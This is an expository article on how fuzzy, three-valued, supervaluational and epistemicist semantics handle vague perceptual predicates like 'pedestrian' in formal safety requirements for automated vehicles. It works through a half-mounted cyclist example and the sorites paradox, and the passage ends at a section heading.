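# Fuzzy, supervaluational and three-valued semantics for vague perceptual predicates in specifications

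## What makes a perceptual predicate vague and a requirement checkable

A predicate is vague if it has borderline cases, objects to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Most words for what a vehicle's sensors detect on a road, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist", "obstacle" and "near", are vague. Safety requirements for automated vehicles contain such words, but the software that checks a vehicle against its requirements needs crisp predicates, which every object either satisfies or doesn't. Logicians have developed three main semantics for vague words. Fuzzy semantics gives each object a membership degree, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the predicate applies to it. Supervaluational semantics counts a sentence as true when it is true under every admissible sharpening, meaning every acceptable way of making its words crisp. Three-valued semantics adds a third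 value to true and false. An engineer needs to know whether each semantics yields a requirement that somebody can check or only moves the sharp boundary somewhere else.

### Formal requirements and their atoms

A formal requirement is a sentence in an artificial language with explicit rules that fix, for any run of a system, whether the sentence is true of that run. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a common choice for vehicles and robots. Its smallest formulas, the atoms, compare some function of the measured signals with zero, so that "speed > 45" is an atom. As Fang, Jin and colleagues set out in *ClarifySTL* (2026), the rules then build upwards. "Not φ" holds at a moment exactly when φ does not hold there. "φ and ψ" holds when both do. "Always φ", over an interval from l to u, holds at time t when φ holds at every moment from t + l to t + u, and "eventually φ" when it holds at one such moment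 or more. Their example is a requirement on an automatic gearbox:

G[0,12] (speed > 45 → F[1,4] (rpm < 2700))

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually". At every moment of the next 12 seconds, if the speed is above 45 m/s, the engine must turn at under 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point between one and four seconds later. A checker reads the two instruments, decides whether each atomic comparison is true, and uses the results to evaluate the formula from the inside out.

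The rule for "not" shows why atomic predicates need definite extensions (a predicate's extension is the set of things it is true of). It makes "not φ" true whenever φ fails to hold, for whatever reason. If "pedestrian" fails to hold of someone only because she is a borderline case, the checker will evaluate "not pedestrian" as true of her, just as it would for a clear non-pedestrian such as a lamp post.

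Instruments measure speed and engine revolutions, but not whether something is a pedestrian. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, point out that STL cannot directly express requirements on a perception system, and they offer a logic that can. It treats each video frame as a set of objects with attributes, including class. One of their requirements is that a newly detected object gets a class within one second and keeps it until it disappears. They ran an object detector on six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and found a violation because an object labelled a cyclist in the first two frames was labelled a pedestrian in the third. The atom "class = pedestrian" is crisp because it is true whenever the software has attached that label. The label need not be correct, so a detector that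 promptly and consistently labelled every cyclist a pedestrian would satisfy the requirement. The logic also allows comparison with ground truth, labels that serve as the correct answers, but whoever produced those labels had to decide how to apply the vague word "pedestrian".

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) approaches the gap with perception contracts. A contract maps each state of the world to a set that contains every output the perception module will produce in that state. This suits distance and heading, which have true values that the set can surround. For an object's class, the contract presupposes a correct answer, which nobody has in a borderline case. The general problem is still open. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists among its research questions how specifications should represent uncertainty rather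 than only Boolean (true-or-false) requirements.

### The half-mounted cyclist

For example, a person astride a bicycle might be pushing herself along with one foot on the ground, 15 m ahead of an automated car. The car must brake within 0.5 s for any pedestrian or cyclist within 20 m ahead. We stipulate, without any measurement, that she is a cyclist to degree 0.6 and a pedestrian to degree 0.4.

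She is a borderline case because further facts would not settle whether she is a pedestrian. One could weigh the load on the saddle, film her foot and ask where she is going, and the question would remain open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* calls this an "absolute borderline case", meaning one that no possible method of inquiry could settle. Three other conditions look similar but call for different remedies.

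An expression is ambiguous if it has several meanings. "Stop when the light is red" may refer to the traffic signal or to the brake light of the car in front, and the writer can repair the sentence by saying which one she meant. She can't repair "pedestrian" this way. If she stipulates that it covers anybody with a foot on the ground, she introduces a new technical term with the same spelling as the ordinary word.

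Generality is breadth. "Vehicle registered in Sweden" covers buses, vans and motorcycles, and yet the register settles every case.

Ignorance is missing information about a question that has an answer. For example, when a parked van hides a person below the shoulders, a car's sensors cannot detect whether she is walking or riding, but someone on the other side of the van can see which she is doing.

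An English judge has considered a case similar to the half-mounted cyclist. In *Crank v Brooks* (1980), a driver had knocked down a woman who was pushing her bicycle over a zebra crossing. Local magistrates dismissed the charge because they thought a cyclist could not become a "foot passenger" at will. The appeal court disagreed, holding that she was walking and that the bicycle in her hands made no difference. Lord Justice Waller added that she would not have been a foot passenger if she had kept one foot on the pedal and pushed herself along as on a scooter. He thus drew a line through the middle of the borderline region for a specific purpose, deciding who has precedence on a crossing. His remark played no part in the outcome, and it leaves open what such a person is instead. A reader copied the law report into a forum on the cycling site road.cc, and the blog London Cyclist also quotes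 Waller's remark.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words also generate a paradox, called the sorites after the Greek word for heap. Imagine a series of 1,001 people with bicycles, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Person 0 walks beside her bicycle and puts no weight on it. Person 1,000 sits on the saddle with both feet on the pedals. Each one in between rests a thousandth more of her weight on the bicycle than the one before, about 70 grams for somebody of 70 kg. Three statements all look true:

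1. Person 0 is a pedestrian.
2. For every n, if person n is a pedestrian, then person n + 1 is a pedestrian.
3. Person 1,000 is not a pedestrian.

These statements contradict one another, because the first statement and a thousand applications of the second imply that person 1,000 is a pedestrian. The second statement is the tolerance principle for "pedestrian", which is that a small enough change never turns a pedestrian into a non-pedestrian. The name "tolerance" comes from the philosopher Crispin Wright, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025).

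The natural response is to give up tolerance, and there is independent evidence against it. The logician George Boolos observed that such a principle also implies, in one leap, that if the first member of the series is a case then so is the last, which is plainly false. The difficulty is what comes in its place. In classical logic, denying that every n has the property amounts to asserting that some n lacks it:

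not for all n (Pn → Pn+1) is equivalent to: for some n, Pn and not Pn+1

So there is a last pedestrian in the row, and the next woman, who differs from her by 70 grams, is not a pedestrian. Few people believe this when they first hear it. Every semantics for vague words has to block the paradox somewhere, and each has a different drawback as a result.

### Four tests of a checkable requirement

Call a requirement checkable if it passes four tests.

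1. Evidence: the checker can compute a verdict from the evidence it has.
2. Agreement: independent assessors with the same evidence reach the same verdict.
3. Composition: the verdicts on the parts of a sentence combine into a sensible verdict on the whole.
4. Reasons: whoever draws a line states why it runs there and not elsewhere.

Many written requirements on perception fail the evidence test. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether an image classifier should be right about every object within range of the lidar (a laser scanner) or only about objects above a certain size in pixels. Until somebody decides, any behaviour is acceptable and nothing can be tested. Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that the instruction to return only images that contain stop signs is easy to understand, but that no specification a developer could act on picks out all and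 only those images. He proposes measuring the system against human labels instead, using recall (the share of the correct images that the system returns) and precision (the share of the returned images that are correct). In his example, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and a system returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly, so its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%. That is good enough for collecting training images, which people can sort through afterwards, but in a moving car the same precision would cause constant needless stops and rear-end collisions. Recall and precision can be computed, but they describe performance over many images and cannot settle a single case, such as the woman ahead of the car.

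Two conscientious annotators could follow the same instructions and still disagree. *Mixed Signals*, a dataset of laser scans of street scenes, has annotator instructions that were published in 2025. They define a pedestrian as an individual travelling on foot and a bicycle as a pedal-driven vehicle with two wheels, and they require the box drawn around a vehicle to include its rider. They don't settle whether a half-mounted cyclist is a rider or a person on foot. One rule is to leave unclear objects unlabelled, but a later rule is to use an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. Electric bikes count as bicycles in the dataset's published definitions but as motorcycles in the annotator instructions. The table for edge cases contains no handling rules.

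Ambiguous wording in road rules can lead different companies to inconsistent interpretations, according to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023). *DeepSTL* (2021) classified 130 English requirements that earlier publications had translated into STL, and found 46 clear, 43 indirect and 41 ambiguous. The proportion may well be higher in ordinary engineering documents, since these requirements had already been formalised. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies for *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*. The practitioners reported difficulties that included specifying edge cases and writing specifications for annotations.

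The composition test matters because requirements are compound sentences. Neither "she is a pedestrian" nor "she is a cyclist" is clearly true, but "she is a pedestrian or a cyclist" seems clearly true, and the braking depends on that sentence. People hedge like this all the time. They can confidently say that a man on the border between tall and average height is one or the other. If a semantics made the disjunction only as true as its truer part, the car would have no clear instruction in a case where every human driver has one. Composition also has to work across a whole system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" to show that one sentence can involve perceiving, deciding and acting, each with its own semantics.

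A vague word's meaning does not determine where to draw a sharp line through its borderline region, so the line cannot be correct in the way a measurement can. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness proposes judging the line by its simplicity, its fruitfulness, and how much settled usage it preserves. In engineering, the consequences of error matter too. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes this point about image classifiers, whose cut-off between two classes depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake is.

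### The default: a fixed threshold

Engineers mostly pick a number. Fang and colleagues built a tool that automates this. A language model searches a requirement for vague expressions and asks the user for missing values until none remain, so "soon" becomes an interval in seconds. In human evaluations, the procedure clarified 93.8% of defective requirements. "Vague" here means underspecified, which fits "signal x2 will decrease", where the writer presumably had an amount in mind and left it out. Even there, the formula can be wrong. The user answers 0.5, meaning a decrease of 0.5, but the finished formula requires x2 to be below 0.5. With "pedestrian", there may be nothing left out. In that case, the user who answers the question is making a decision, which the tool records as a clarification.

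A threshold does well on evidence and agreement, provided that the quantity below it is measurable, and it restores the crisp atoms that the rules of the logic need. Composition is less safe than it looks. Let an object count as a pedestrian, or as a cyclist, when its degree is at least t. For the half-mounted cyclist:

| Threshold t | Pedestrian (0.4)? | Cyclist (0.6)? | Must the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
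| 0.3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | no | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.7, the requirement doesn't cover her, although she is a person on the road 15 m ahead and everybody would call her either a pedestrian or a cyclist. With a threshold of 0.3, the car brakes, but she counts as both, which breaks any rule elsewhere in the specification that nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist. She counts as exactly one of the two only if the threshold is above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6, and that range would be different for a person with other degrees of membership.

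The default is weakest on the reasons test. One can argue for a low threshold by citing the harm of hitting somebody, but that harm is a good reason to brake, not a reason to think that the person is a pedestrian. Berry concedes a similar difficulty with his own measures, and asks what should happen when one value just misses its threshold while all the others beat theirs.

### The view that the boundary was there all along

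Epistemicism is the view that a vague word already has a sharp boundary and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, one of the 1,001 people is the last pedestrian, the tolerance principle is false at exactly that point, and nobody can find out who she is.

The main argument for epistemicism is that it keeps every statement true or false and leaves classical logic unchanged, including the step from "tolerance is false" to "there is a last pedestrian". Rival theories have to change the logic or the account of truth to avoid that conclusion.

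Epistemicists also explain why we don't know where the boundary is. Timothy Williamson's explanation rests on a margin for error: where knowledge is inexact, one can know that person n is a pedestrian only if person n + 1 is one too, since otherwise the judgment was right by luck. If person k is the last pedestrian, person k + 1 is not one, so nobody can know that person k is. Baumgaertner's *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals* adds a mechanism that does not depend on Williamson's principle. In its example, a classifier stores examples of middle age, at first 40, 47 and 50, and accepts any age from five years below the lowest to five years above the highest, so from 35 to 55. When it is shown a person of 53, it accepts her, stores 53, and now accepts ages up to 58. The boundary is always sharp, but testing cases near it can move it. If human categories behave like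 this, failure to find a boundary is poor evidence that there is none.

The main objection is that nothing seems to put the boundary at person k, since nobody chose it and no natural division separates her from her neighbour. Williamson answers that meaning depends on use, so the boundary is a function of all speakers' dispositions to apply the word. But nobody knows the function or can survey all those dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, the function must be unknowable, because we could recognise it only by seeing that it gave the right boundaries. The objection does not refute Williamson's view, since it does not show that such a function cannot exist. But many find unknowable boundaries, fixed by an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of use, harder to accept than a revised logic.

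The dispute matters less to a verifier than one might expect. If epistemicism is true, "pedestrian" has the definite extension that STL requires, and classical logic handles composition. But the predicate still fails the evidence test, because no sensor or expert can determine which side of the line the half-mounted cyclist is on. An engineer who accepts epistemicism must therefore choose a threshold like everyone else, and her choice may be wrong about the meaning of the word in a way that no test could reveal.

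## Three-valued and fuzzy connectives

Epistemicists keep two truth values and accept a boundary that nobody can find. Many-valued logicians instead allow values between true and false, and they assign one to "she is a pedestrian", said of the half-mounted cyclist. They also write new rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". These rules are truth-functional, which means that the values of the parts determine the value of the whole sentence.

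### Strong Kleene logic

The smallest such logic has three values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for sentences that are neither. The logician Stephen Kleene drew up its tables and thought of ½ as "undefined". Stephan Körner and Michael Tye, both philosophers, later used it for borderline sentences. "Not" turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and leaves ½ as it is. The other connectives work like this:

| p | q | p and q | p or q | if p then q |
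|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can work out each row by asking what would happen if the ½ became 1 or 0. "0 and ½" is 0 because the sentence would be false either way. "1 and ½" is ½ because the sentence would be true if the ½ became 1 and false if it became 0. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, notes that these are the strongest tables in which replacing a ½ with 1 or 0 never changes a result that is already 1 or 0.

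The whole table can also be computed arithmetically. The value of "p and q" is the smaller of the two values, min(p, q), and the value of "p or q" is the larger, max(p, q). "Not p" has the value 1 − p. "If p then q" is treated as "not p, or q", so its value is max(1 − p, q). For example, "if ½ then 0" is max(½, 0) = ½.

The law of excluded middle, "P or not P", is therefore not always true. When P is ½, so is "not P", and "or" takes the larger of the two values, which is still ½. Every sentence made with these connectives gets ½ when all its parts have ½, so the logic has no tautologies (sentences that are true whatever values their parts have). This is awkward if ½ means "true or false, but I don't know which", since "P or not P" would then be true in either case. Hazen and Pelletier (2017), in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*, point out that the tables fit that reading only if one ignores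 how the connectives interact.

The half-mounted cyclist causes the same problem. "She is a pedestrian" and "she is a cyclist" both have the value ½, so "she is a pedestrian or a cyclist" does too, although it seems clearly true. If the car does not brake, the requirement "if she is a pedestrian or a cyclist, the car brakes" also has the value ½.

### The Logic of Paradox

Whether a sentence with value ½ counts as acceptable depends on the logic's designated values, which are the values it treats as acceptable. Strong Kleene logic designates only 1. The Logic of Paradox, which Graham Priest proposed in 1979, has the same truth tables but designates both 1 and ½. Its middle value means "both true and false", so a sentence with that value is still true, though also false.

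With the lower standard, every classical tautology becomes acceptable again, including "P or not P". But modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", is no longer valid. If p is ½ and q is 0, then "if p then q" is ½, so both premises are acceptable but the conclusion is false. The rule is valid in strong Kleene logic, because two premises with the value 1 always lead to a conclusion with the value 1. The logician Solomon Feferman, whom Hazen and Pelletier quote, concluded that nobody could carry on sustained ordinary reasoning in either logic. Hazen and Pelletier think that adding a better conditional can fix this.

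The sorites therefore fails for different reasons in the two logics. Suppose that persons 300 to 700 in the row of 1,001 are borderline. No step "if person n is a pedestrian, so is person n + 1" is false, but each step from person 299 to person 701 has the value ½. In strong Kleene logic, the argument fails because these premises are not true. In the Logic of Paradox, all the premises are acceptable, but the inference from person 700 to person 701 fails.

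The choice of designated values can change a verifier's verdict. If the car does not brake for the half-mounted cyclist, the braking requirement has the value ½. A checker that designates only 1 won't certify the car. A checker that uses the Logic of Paradox, which also designates ½, will certify it, but will also accept the statement that the car broke the requirement, because the negation of ½ is ½.

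### Fuzzy sets

Three values divide the row of cyclists at two places, between true and borderline and between borderline and false, and neither boundary looks any sharper than the single one did. One response is to use all the numbers from 0 to 1 as values. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) supplied the mathematics. It defines a membership function, which assigns each object x a degree of membership f(x). An ordinary set is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1. Zadeh's example is the set of numbers much greater than 1, to which 5 belongs to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 to degree 1. He calls the function "precise, albeit subjective".

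A membership degree is not a probability, and Zadeh insists that the notion is not statistical at all. Our stipulation that the half-mounted cyclist is a pedestrian to degree 0.4 does not mean that she has a 40% chance of turning out to be one, because there is nothing left to find out about her.

Zadeh used the same arithmetic as Kleene. If an object x belongs to a set to degree f(x), it belongs to the complement to degree 1 − f(x). Its degree in the intersection of two sets is the smaller of its degrees in each, and its degree in the union is the larger. When the degrees are restricted to 0, ½ and 1, these operations give the strong Kleene tables.

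### Three families of connectives

Taking the minimum is one of several ways to combine degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, logicians usually require four things of a fuzzy "and": the order of the parts doesn't matter, their grouping doesn't matter, raising one part never lowers the whole, and combining a with 1 gives a. A function that meets these conditions is called a t-norm. The most important continuous t-norms are the Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz t-norms, because every other continuous t-norm can be built from pieces of these three.

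| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | a × b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − a × b | min(1, a + b) |
| if a then b, where a ≤ b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if a then b, where a > b | b | b ÷ a | 1 − a + b |

Each "or" and each "if" is defined from the corresponding "and". "a or b" means "not both not-a and not-b", with 1 − x as negation, and *t-Norm Logic* (Kettinger, 2025) tabulates the resulting disjunctions. The value of "if a then b" is the largest truth value z for which "a and z" is no greater than b. This makes the conditional as true as it can be without modus ponens producing a conclusion truer than b. With the product as "and", for example, the value is b ÷ a when a is greater than b.

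The term "fuzzy logic" may refer to any of these, or to a mixture. Hajek (2005) records that Joseph Goguen used the product with its own implication in a 1968–1969 paper, while Zadeh in 1975 combined min, max and 1 − x with the Łukasiewicz implication.

### The braking requirement

The half-mounted cyclist is a pedestrian to degree 0.4 and a cyclist to degree 0.6. For "pedestrian and cyclist", Gödel's rule gives min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4, the product rule gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and Łukasiewicz's rule gives max(0, 0.4 + 0.6 − 1) = 0. For "pedestrian or cyclist", the corresponding rules give, in the same order, max(0.4, 0.6) = 0.6, 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.76, and min(1, 0.4 + 0.6) = 1.

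Only Łukasiewicz's rules agree with the intuition that she is certainly one or the other and certainly not both, and they do so because 0.4 and 0.6 happen to add up to 1. If we had called her a cyclist to degree 0.8, she would have been both to degree 0.2. Supervaluationists argue that no truth-functional rule can respect such links between statements in general. Łukasiewicz's rules also give "She is a cyclist and she is a cyclist" the value max(0, 0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2, so saying the same thing twice makes it less true. Some logicians want this because using a partly true assumption twice is riskier than using it once. It also cannot simply be removed, since Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proved in 1980 that a fuzzy logic which keeps excluded middle must give up either the rule that repeating a statement leaves its truth unchanged or the distributive laws.

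"She is within 20 m" is true to degree 1, so it changes nothing. If the car does not brake, "the car brakes within 0.5 s" has degree 0.

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.6 | 0.76 | 1 |
| The car brakes in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| If pedestrian or cyclist, the car brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three families return 0, a total violation, which seems right, but they do so for different reasons. Suppose that the object ahead is a shop mannequin on wheels, a pedestrian to degree 0.01 and a cyclist to degree 0. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, a car that drives on satisfies the requirement to degree 1 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.99. Under Gödel's rules and the product, it satisfies the requirement to degree 0, as if it had ignored a person on foot. If the mannequin were a pedestrian to degree 0, all three families would return 1. Gödel's rules and the product therefore bring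 back a sharp boundary at the bottom of the scale, between objects that are not pedestrians or cyclists at all and objects that are either one to any degree. A tiny error in estimating a degree could change the verdict from complete compliance to complete violation. Łukasiewicz's logic is the only t-norm logic whose connectives are all continuous, so a small change in the degrees of the parts never causes a jump in the degree of the whole.

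Zadeh's mixture of 1975 gives another answer for the half-mounted cyclist. Its "or" is the maximum, so the condition is true to degree 0.6 and the requirement is true to degree 1 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.4. A car that ignores her has then complied to degree 0.4.

The families also disagree when the braking itself is a matter of degree. Suppose the engineers soften "within 0.5 s" so that a car which brakes slightly late counts as braking in time to degree 0.7. Under Gödel's rules the condition has degree 0.6, which is no higher than the consequent's 0.7, so the requirement has degree 1. Under the product rules the condition has degree 0.76, and the requirement has degree 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.92. Under Łukasiewicz's rules the condition has degree 1 and the requirement 0.7. Two assessors with identical evidence and membership degrees could therefore report different results unless the specification also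 fixed the connectives.

### The fuzzy answer to the sorites

Fuzzy logicians can explain why the tolerance principle looks true. Let person n in the row be a pedestrian to degree 1 − n/1,000. Person 0 is one to degree 1, person 1,000 to degree 0, and the half-mounted cyclist, at 0.4, is person 600. By Łukasiewicz's rule, each step "if person n is a pedestrian, so is person n + 1" has the value

1 − (1 − n/1,000) + (1 − (n + 1)/1,000) = 0.999

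Each step is almost true, and people who hear one treat it as true. But each use of modus ponens lowers the guaranteed degree of truth by 0.001. From "person 0 is a pedestrian" (1) and the first step (0.999), we may conclude only that person 1 is a pedestrian to degree at least max(0, 1 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.999. After 400 steps the guaranteed degree is 0.6, and after 1,000 it is 0.

The same rules give a very low value to the implausible claim that there is a last pedestrian. For any n, "person n is a pedestrian and person n + 1 is not" has the value (1 − n/1,000) + (n + 1)/1,000 − 1 = 0.001. A "some" sentence takes the least upper bound of its instances' values, so "some person is the last pedestrian" is true only to degree 0.001.

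This answer works only with certain connectives. If "and" takes the minimum, the conjunction of a thousand premises, each true to degree 0.999, is also true to degree 0.999, so the losses don't add up. The minimum also raises the last-pedestrian sentence to 0.5. With Gödel's implication, the later steps are far from almost true, and the step from person 899 to person 900 gets only 0.1.

Logicians disagree about whether the sorites is then invalid or is valid with a slightly untrue premise. It is valid if validity means that wholly true premises guarantee a wholly true conclusion. Kenton Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument cannot have a conclusion less true than its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, since two steps that are each true to degree 0.999 already lower the conclusion to 0.998.

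### Pass or fail

A safety case must end in a verdict, so someone has to designate which degrees count as a pass and decide whether, for example, 0.76 is enough. Fuzzy logic usually designates only 1, but logicians have also studied systems that designate every degree from some number t upwards. Zadeh suggested two cut-offs, so that an object belongs to the set if its degree is above the higher one, doesn't belong if it is below the lower one, and is indeterminate in between. He noted that this leads back to Kleene's three values.

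Let d be the degree to which an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist, and let t be the lowest degree of satisfaction the engineers accept. Under Łukasiewicz's rules, a car that does not brake satisfies the requirement to degree 1 − d, so it passes whenever d is at most 1 − t. If t is 0.95, the car must brake for everything with d above 0.05. The acceptance threshold on the requirement therefore sets a sharp threshold on the vague predicate. Under Gödel's rules or the product rules, the car must brake for everything with d above 0, whatever positive t the engineers choose.

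Combining the degrees before applying a threshold may still help. Applying a threshold of 0.7 to each word separately left the half-mounted cyclist outside the requirement. If the threshold applies to the whole phrase "pedestrian or cyclist", she is covered under the product rules (0.76) and Łukasiewicz's rules (1). She is not covered under Gödel's rules, which take the larger of the two degrees, because neither degree reaches 0.7. For any sentence made only of "and" and "or", applying a threshold after Gödel's connectives gives the same verdicts as applying the same threshold to each predicate first.

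### How speakers combine degrees

Gödel's connectives nevertheless best match ordinary speech, according to an experiment by Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), reported in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*. They recruited 295 people online and excluded 13, ten for rating a clear case the wrong way round and three for leaving most sliders untouched. Each participant saw one of 12 adjectives and eight items with their measurements, such as "tall" and eight students with their heights. Participants first moved a slider for each student to show how well "tall" applied. They then rated four sentences about the same students, such as "all of the students who drink coffee are tall", and were told which students drank coffee. The sentences used "all", "some", "none", "two", "three" or a list of two or three named items.

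The researchers used each person's own ratings to compute what each logic predicts for that person. If someone rated student A tall to degree 0.8 and student B to degree 0.6, then "A and B are tall" should get 0.6 under Gödel's rule, 0.48 under the product rule and 0.4 under Łukasiewicz's. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual ratings for the sentences they had designed as borderline, and added a baseline that always predicted 0.5.

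Gödel's logic had the smallest errors overall. On lists of two items the three logics did about equally well, which may be why earlier studies could not tell them apart. With more items, the degrees of truth predicted by the other two drop quickly. If three students are each tall to degree 0.8, "all three are tall" is true to degree 0.8 by Gödel's rule, but 0.51 by the product rule and 0.4 by Łukasiewicz's. On some sentence types, including lists of three, the product and Łukasiewicz logics did worse than the constant guess. The translation of "two" and "three" into logic is open to dispute, but the result does not depend on it, because it also holds for lists, whose translation is not in dispute.

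It does not show that speakers think in degrees of truth. Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that, for these sentences, an epistemicist who assigns probabilities to the unknown boundary makes the same predictions. If a single unknown height separates tall students from the rest, both students are tall exactly when the shorter one is, so the probability that both are tall is the smaller of the two probabilities.

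The experiment also tested one adjective applied to several things, whereas the braking requirement applies two nouns to one person. The researchers leave mixed cases such as "tall and rich" to later work, and they cite a study by Igor Douven in which no fuzzy "and" predicted well how far something counts as a blue vase from how blue it is and how much of a vase it is. The finding therefore only weakly supports using the minimum for "pedestrian and cyclist". It is more troubling for the sorites, because under the minimum the losses do not add up. A defender can reply that Łukasiewicz's logic also includes the minimum as a second, weaker "and", which speakers use in conversation, while chains of reasoning call for the strong one. This reply is consistent, but "pedestrian or cyclist" in ordinary speech would then presumably take the weak "or", the maximum, which again gives the half-mounted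 cyclist a value of 0.6.

### Smith's case for degrees, and the charge of false precision

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that vagueness requires degrees of truth. His closeness principle holds that statements of the same form about indistinguishable objects should be close in truth. Persons 599 and 600 differ by only 70 grams in the weight they put on the bicycle, so "599 is a pedestrian" and "600 is a pedestrian" should be about equally true. With two truth values, some pair of neighbours in the row must differ by the full distance from true to false, and with three, some pair must still differ by half that distance. Degrees allow every pair to differ by 0.001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites, degrees also fit comparisons. For example, if John is balder than Jo, "John is bald" can be truer than "Jo is bald".

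Critics answer that the numbers are invented. Rosanna Keefe, whom Dinis quotes, asks what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. She finds picking one exact function from objects to degrees as unacceptable as picking one exact boundary. Fermüller notes in *On the Algorithmic Complexity of Vague Descriptions* that people use vague words partly because they take little effort, yet a degree generally takes more bits to transmit than "true" or "false". Another objection is that numerical degrees make any two cases comparable, but a person coasting fast with little weight on the saddle and a person barely moving with more weight on it may not be comparable as pedestrians.

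Robin Giles devised a betting game in 1974 that offers one way to interpret degrees of truth. Each simple statement has a test that sometimes fails, and whoever asserts the statement pays a dollar when it does. Suppose the test for "cyclist" fails 40% of the time and the test for "pedestrian" 60%. Someone who asserts "pedestrian or cyclist" may choose which to defend, so they pick "cyclist" and expect to lose 40 cents. One minus the expected loss in dollars is 0.6, the value that Łukasiewicz's logic assigns with its weak "or". Degrees could be measured this way if someone can say what the test for "cyclist" is and why its failure rate should count as a degree of truth.

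One can also try to avoid exact numbers by using Gödel's logic, where whether a sentence has the value 1 depends only on the order of the degrees. An engineer who accepts a sentence only if its value is 1 would then have to defend a ranking rather than the exact number 0.322, but the car would have to brake for the mannequin.

Smith's own reply is to give up the idea of a single correct assignment. His fuzzy plurivaluationism holds that a vague word has many acceptable membership functions and that nothing in our use of the word selects one of them. Suppose that each acceptable function makes the half-mounted cyclist a pedestrian to some degree between 0.3 and 0.5, and a cyclist to 1 minus that degree. Under Gödel's rule, "pedestrian or cyclist" then has a degree between 0.5 and 0.7, so a checker with an acceptance threshold of 0.6 accepts the phrase on some functions and rejects it on others.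 Under Łukasiewicz's rule, the phrase has degree 1 on all of them. Smith does not have to answer Keefe's question about 0.322, but an engineer who follows him must state which membership functions are acceptable, and "acceptable" is also vague.

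## Supervaluation and the logical links between borderline predicates

Supervaluationism, which is older than Smith's theory, uses many acceptable sharp boundaries where Smith uses many acceptable membership functions. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these boundaries. Henryk Mehlberg had the idea in 1958, and Kit Fine developed it into a full semantics in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975).

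Bradley (2007), in *Fuzzy Logic and Supervaluationism*, retells Mehlberg's example of the name "Toronto". The city has no exact boundary, and different ways of drawing one include different trees, so "Toronto has an odd number of trees" is true on some boundaries and false on others. "Toronto is in Canada" is true on all of them, and is therefore true even though nobody has settled where Toronto ends.

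### Admissible sharpenings and supertruth

An admissible sharpening makes every vague word in a language crisp at once. It must leave the clear cases as they are and keep the logical links between borderline statements, which Fine calls penumbral connections. He illustrates vagueness with an invented word for numbers. Every number above 15 is "nice", every number below 13 is not, and no rule covers 13, 14 or 15. There are eight ways to settle those three numbers. Suppose we add the rule that any number larger than a nice number is also nice. Calling 13 nice and 14 not nice is then inadmissible, and only four ways remain, with the nice numbers starting at 13, 14, 15 or 16.

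A sentence is supertrue if it is true under every admissible sharpening, and superfalse if it is false under every one. Otherwise it has no truth value. "14 is nice" has no truth value, but "if 14 is nice, so is 15" is supertrue. This conditional expresses an internal link, which connects cases of a single predicate. An external link connects different predicates, as in "nothing is both a pedestrian and a cyclist".

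The ordinary two-valued rules for "not", "and" and "or" apply under each sharpening. Every tautology of classical logic is therefore supertrue, including "she is a pedestrian or she is not", whereas strong Kleene logic has no tautologies. Fine's motto for the theory is that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

The operator "definitely" expresses supertruth inside the language. "Definitely φ" is true when φ is true under every admissible sharpening, and false otherwise. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) defines the corresponding operator of its logic in the same way. For the half-mounted cyclist, "she is definitely a pedestrian" and "she is definitely not a pedestrian" are both false. As long as it is clear which sharpenings are admissible, "definitely φ" has no borderline cases.

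### The argument against truth-functional logics

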